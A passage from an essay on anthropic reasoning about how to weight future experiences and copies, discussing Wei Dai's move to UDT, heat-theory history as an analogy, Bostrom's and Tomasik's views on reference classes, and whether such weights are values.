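Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem since 1997. Early on, he spent quite a bit of time trying to make sense of probabilities for future experiences, but he eventually gave up on them in favour of UDT. In 2009 he didn't want to discourage others, and said he could easily have overlooked something. In 2021 he reported that he knew of no significant progress. He said he had mostly stopped working on the problem because progress was slow and other work seemed more valuable, such as protecting a future in which people can keep making progress on philosophical problems. He thought other people on LessWrong had lost interest too, perhaps for similar reasons.

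This counts against anyone who expected a quick solution, but it doesn't rule out a simple one. Rumford published his findings about cannons in 1798, and Carnot was still using caloric 26 years later. Dai's report also covers a period when few people on the forum seem to have been trying.

Part of the answer may instead be a choice. On the caring view the weights are values, and Bostrom suspects that choosing a reference class will always be partly subjective. Tomasik, who reports Bostrom's view in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, is more bothered that "a set of observers" isn't well defined. If he is right, we may have to decide who counts as an observer before we can work out the weights.

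Yudkowsky's thesis allows for this. *Mixed Reference* ends by promising a similar treatment of fairness and goodness, so an account that turned weights into values wouldn't necessarily add a third kind of thing. Such an account could make it obvious that the weights express values without making it obvious what the weights should be. Two people could then understand the coin-and-copies case completely, and one would still pay up to 1/2 for a ticket while the other would pay up to 2/3. The history of heat is a poor guide to that outcome, because learning that heat is motion didn't make temperature a matter of choice.
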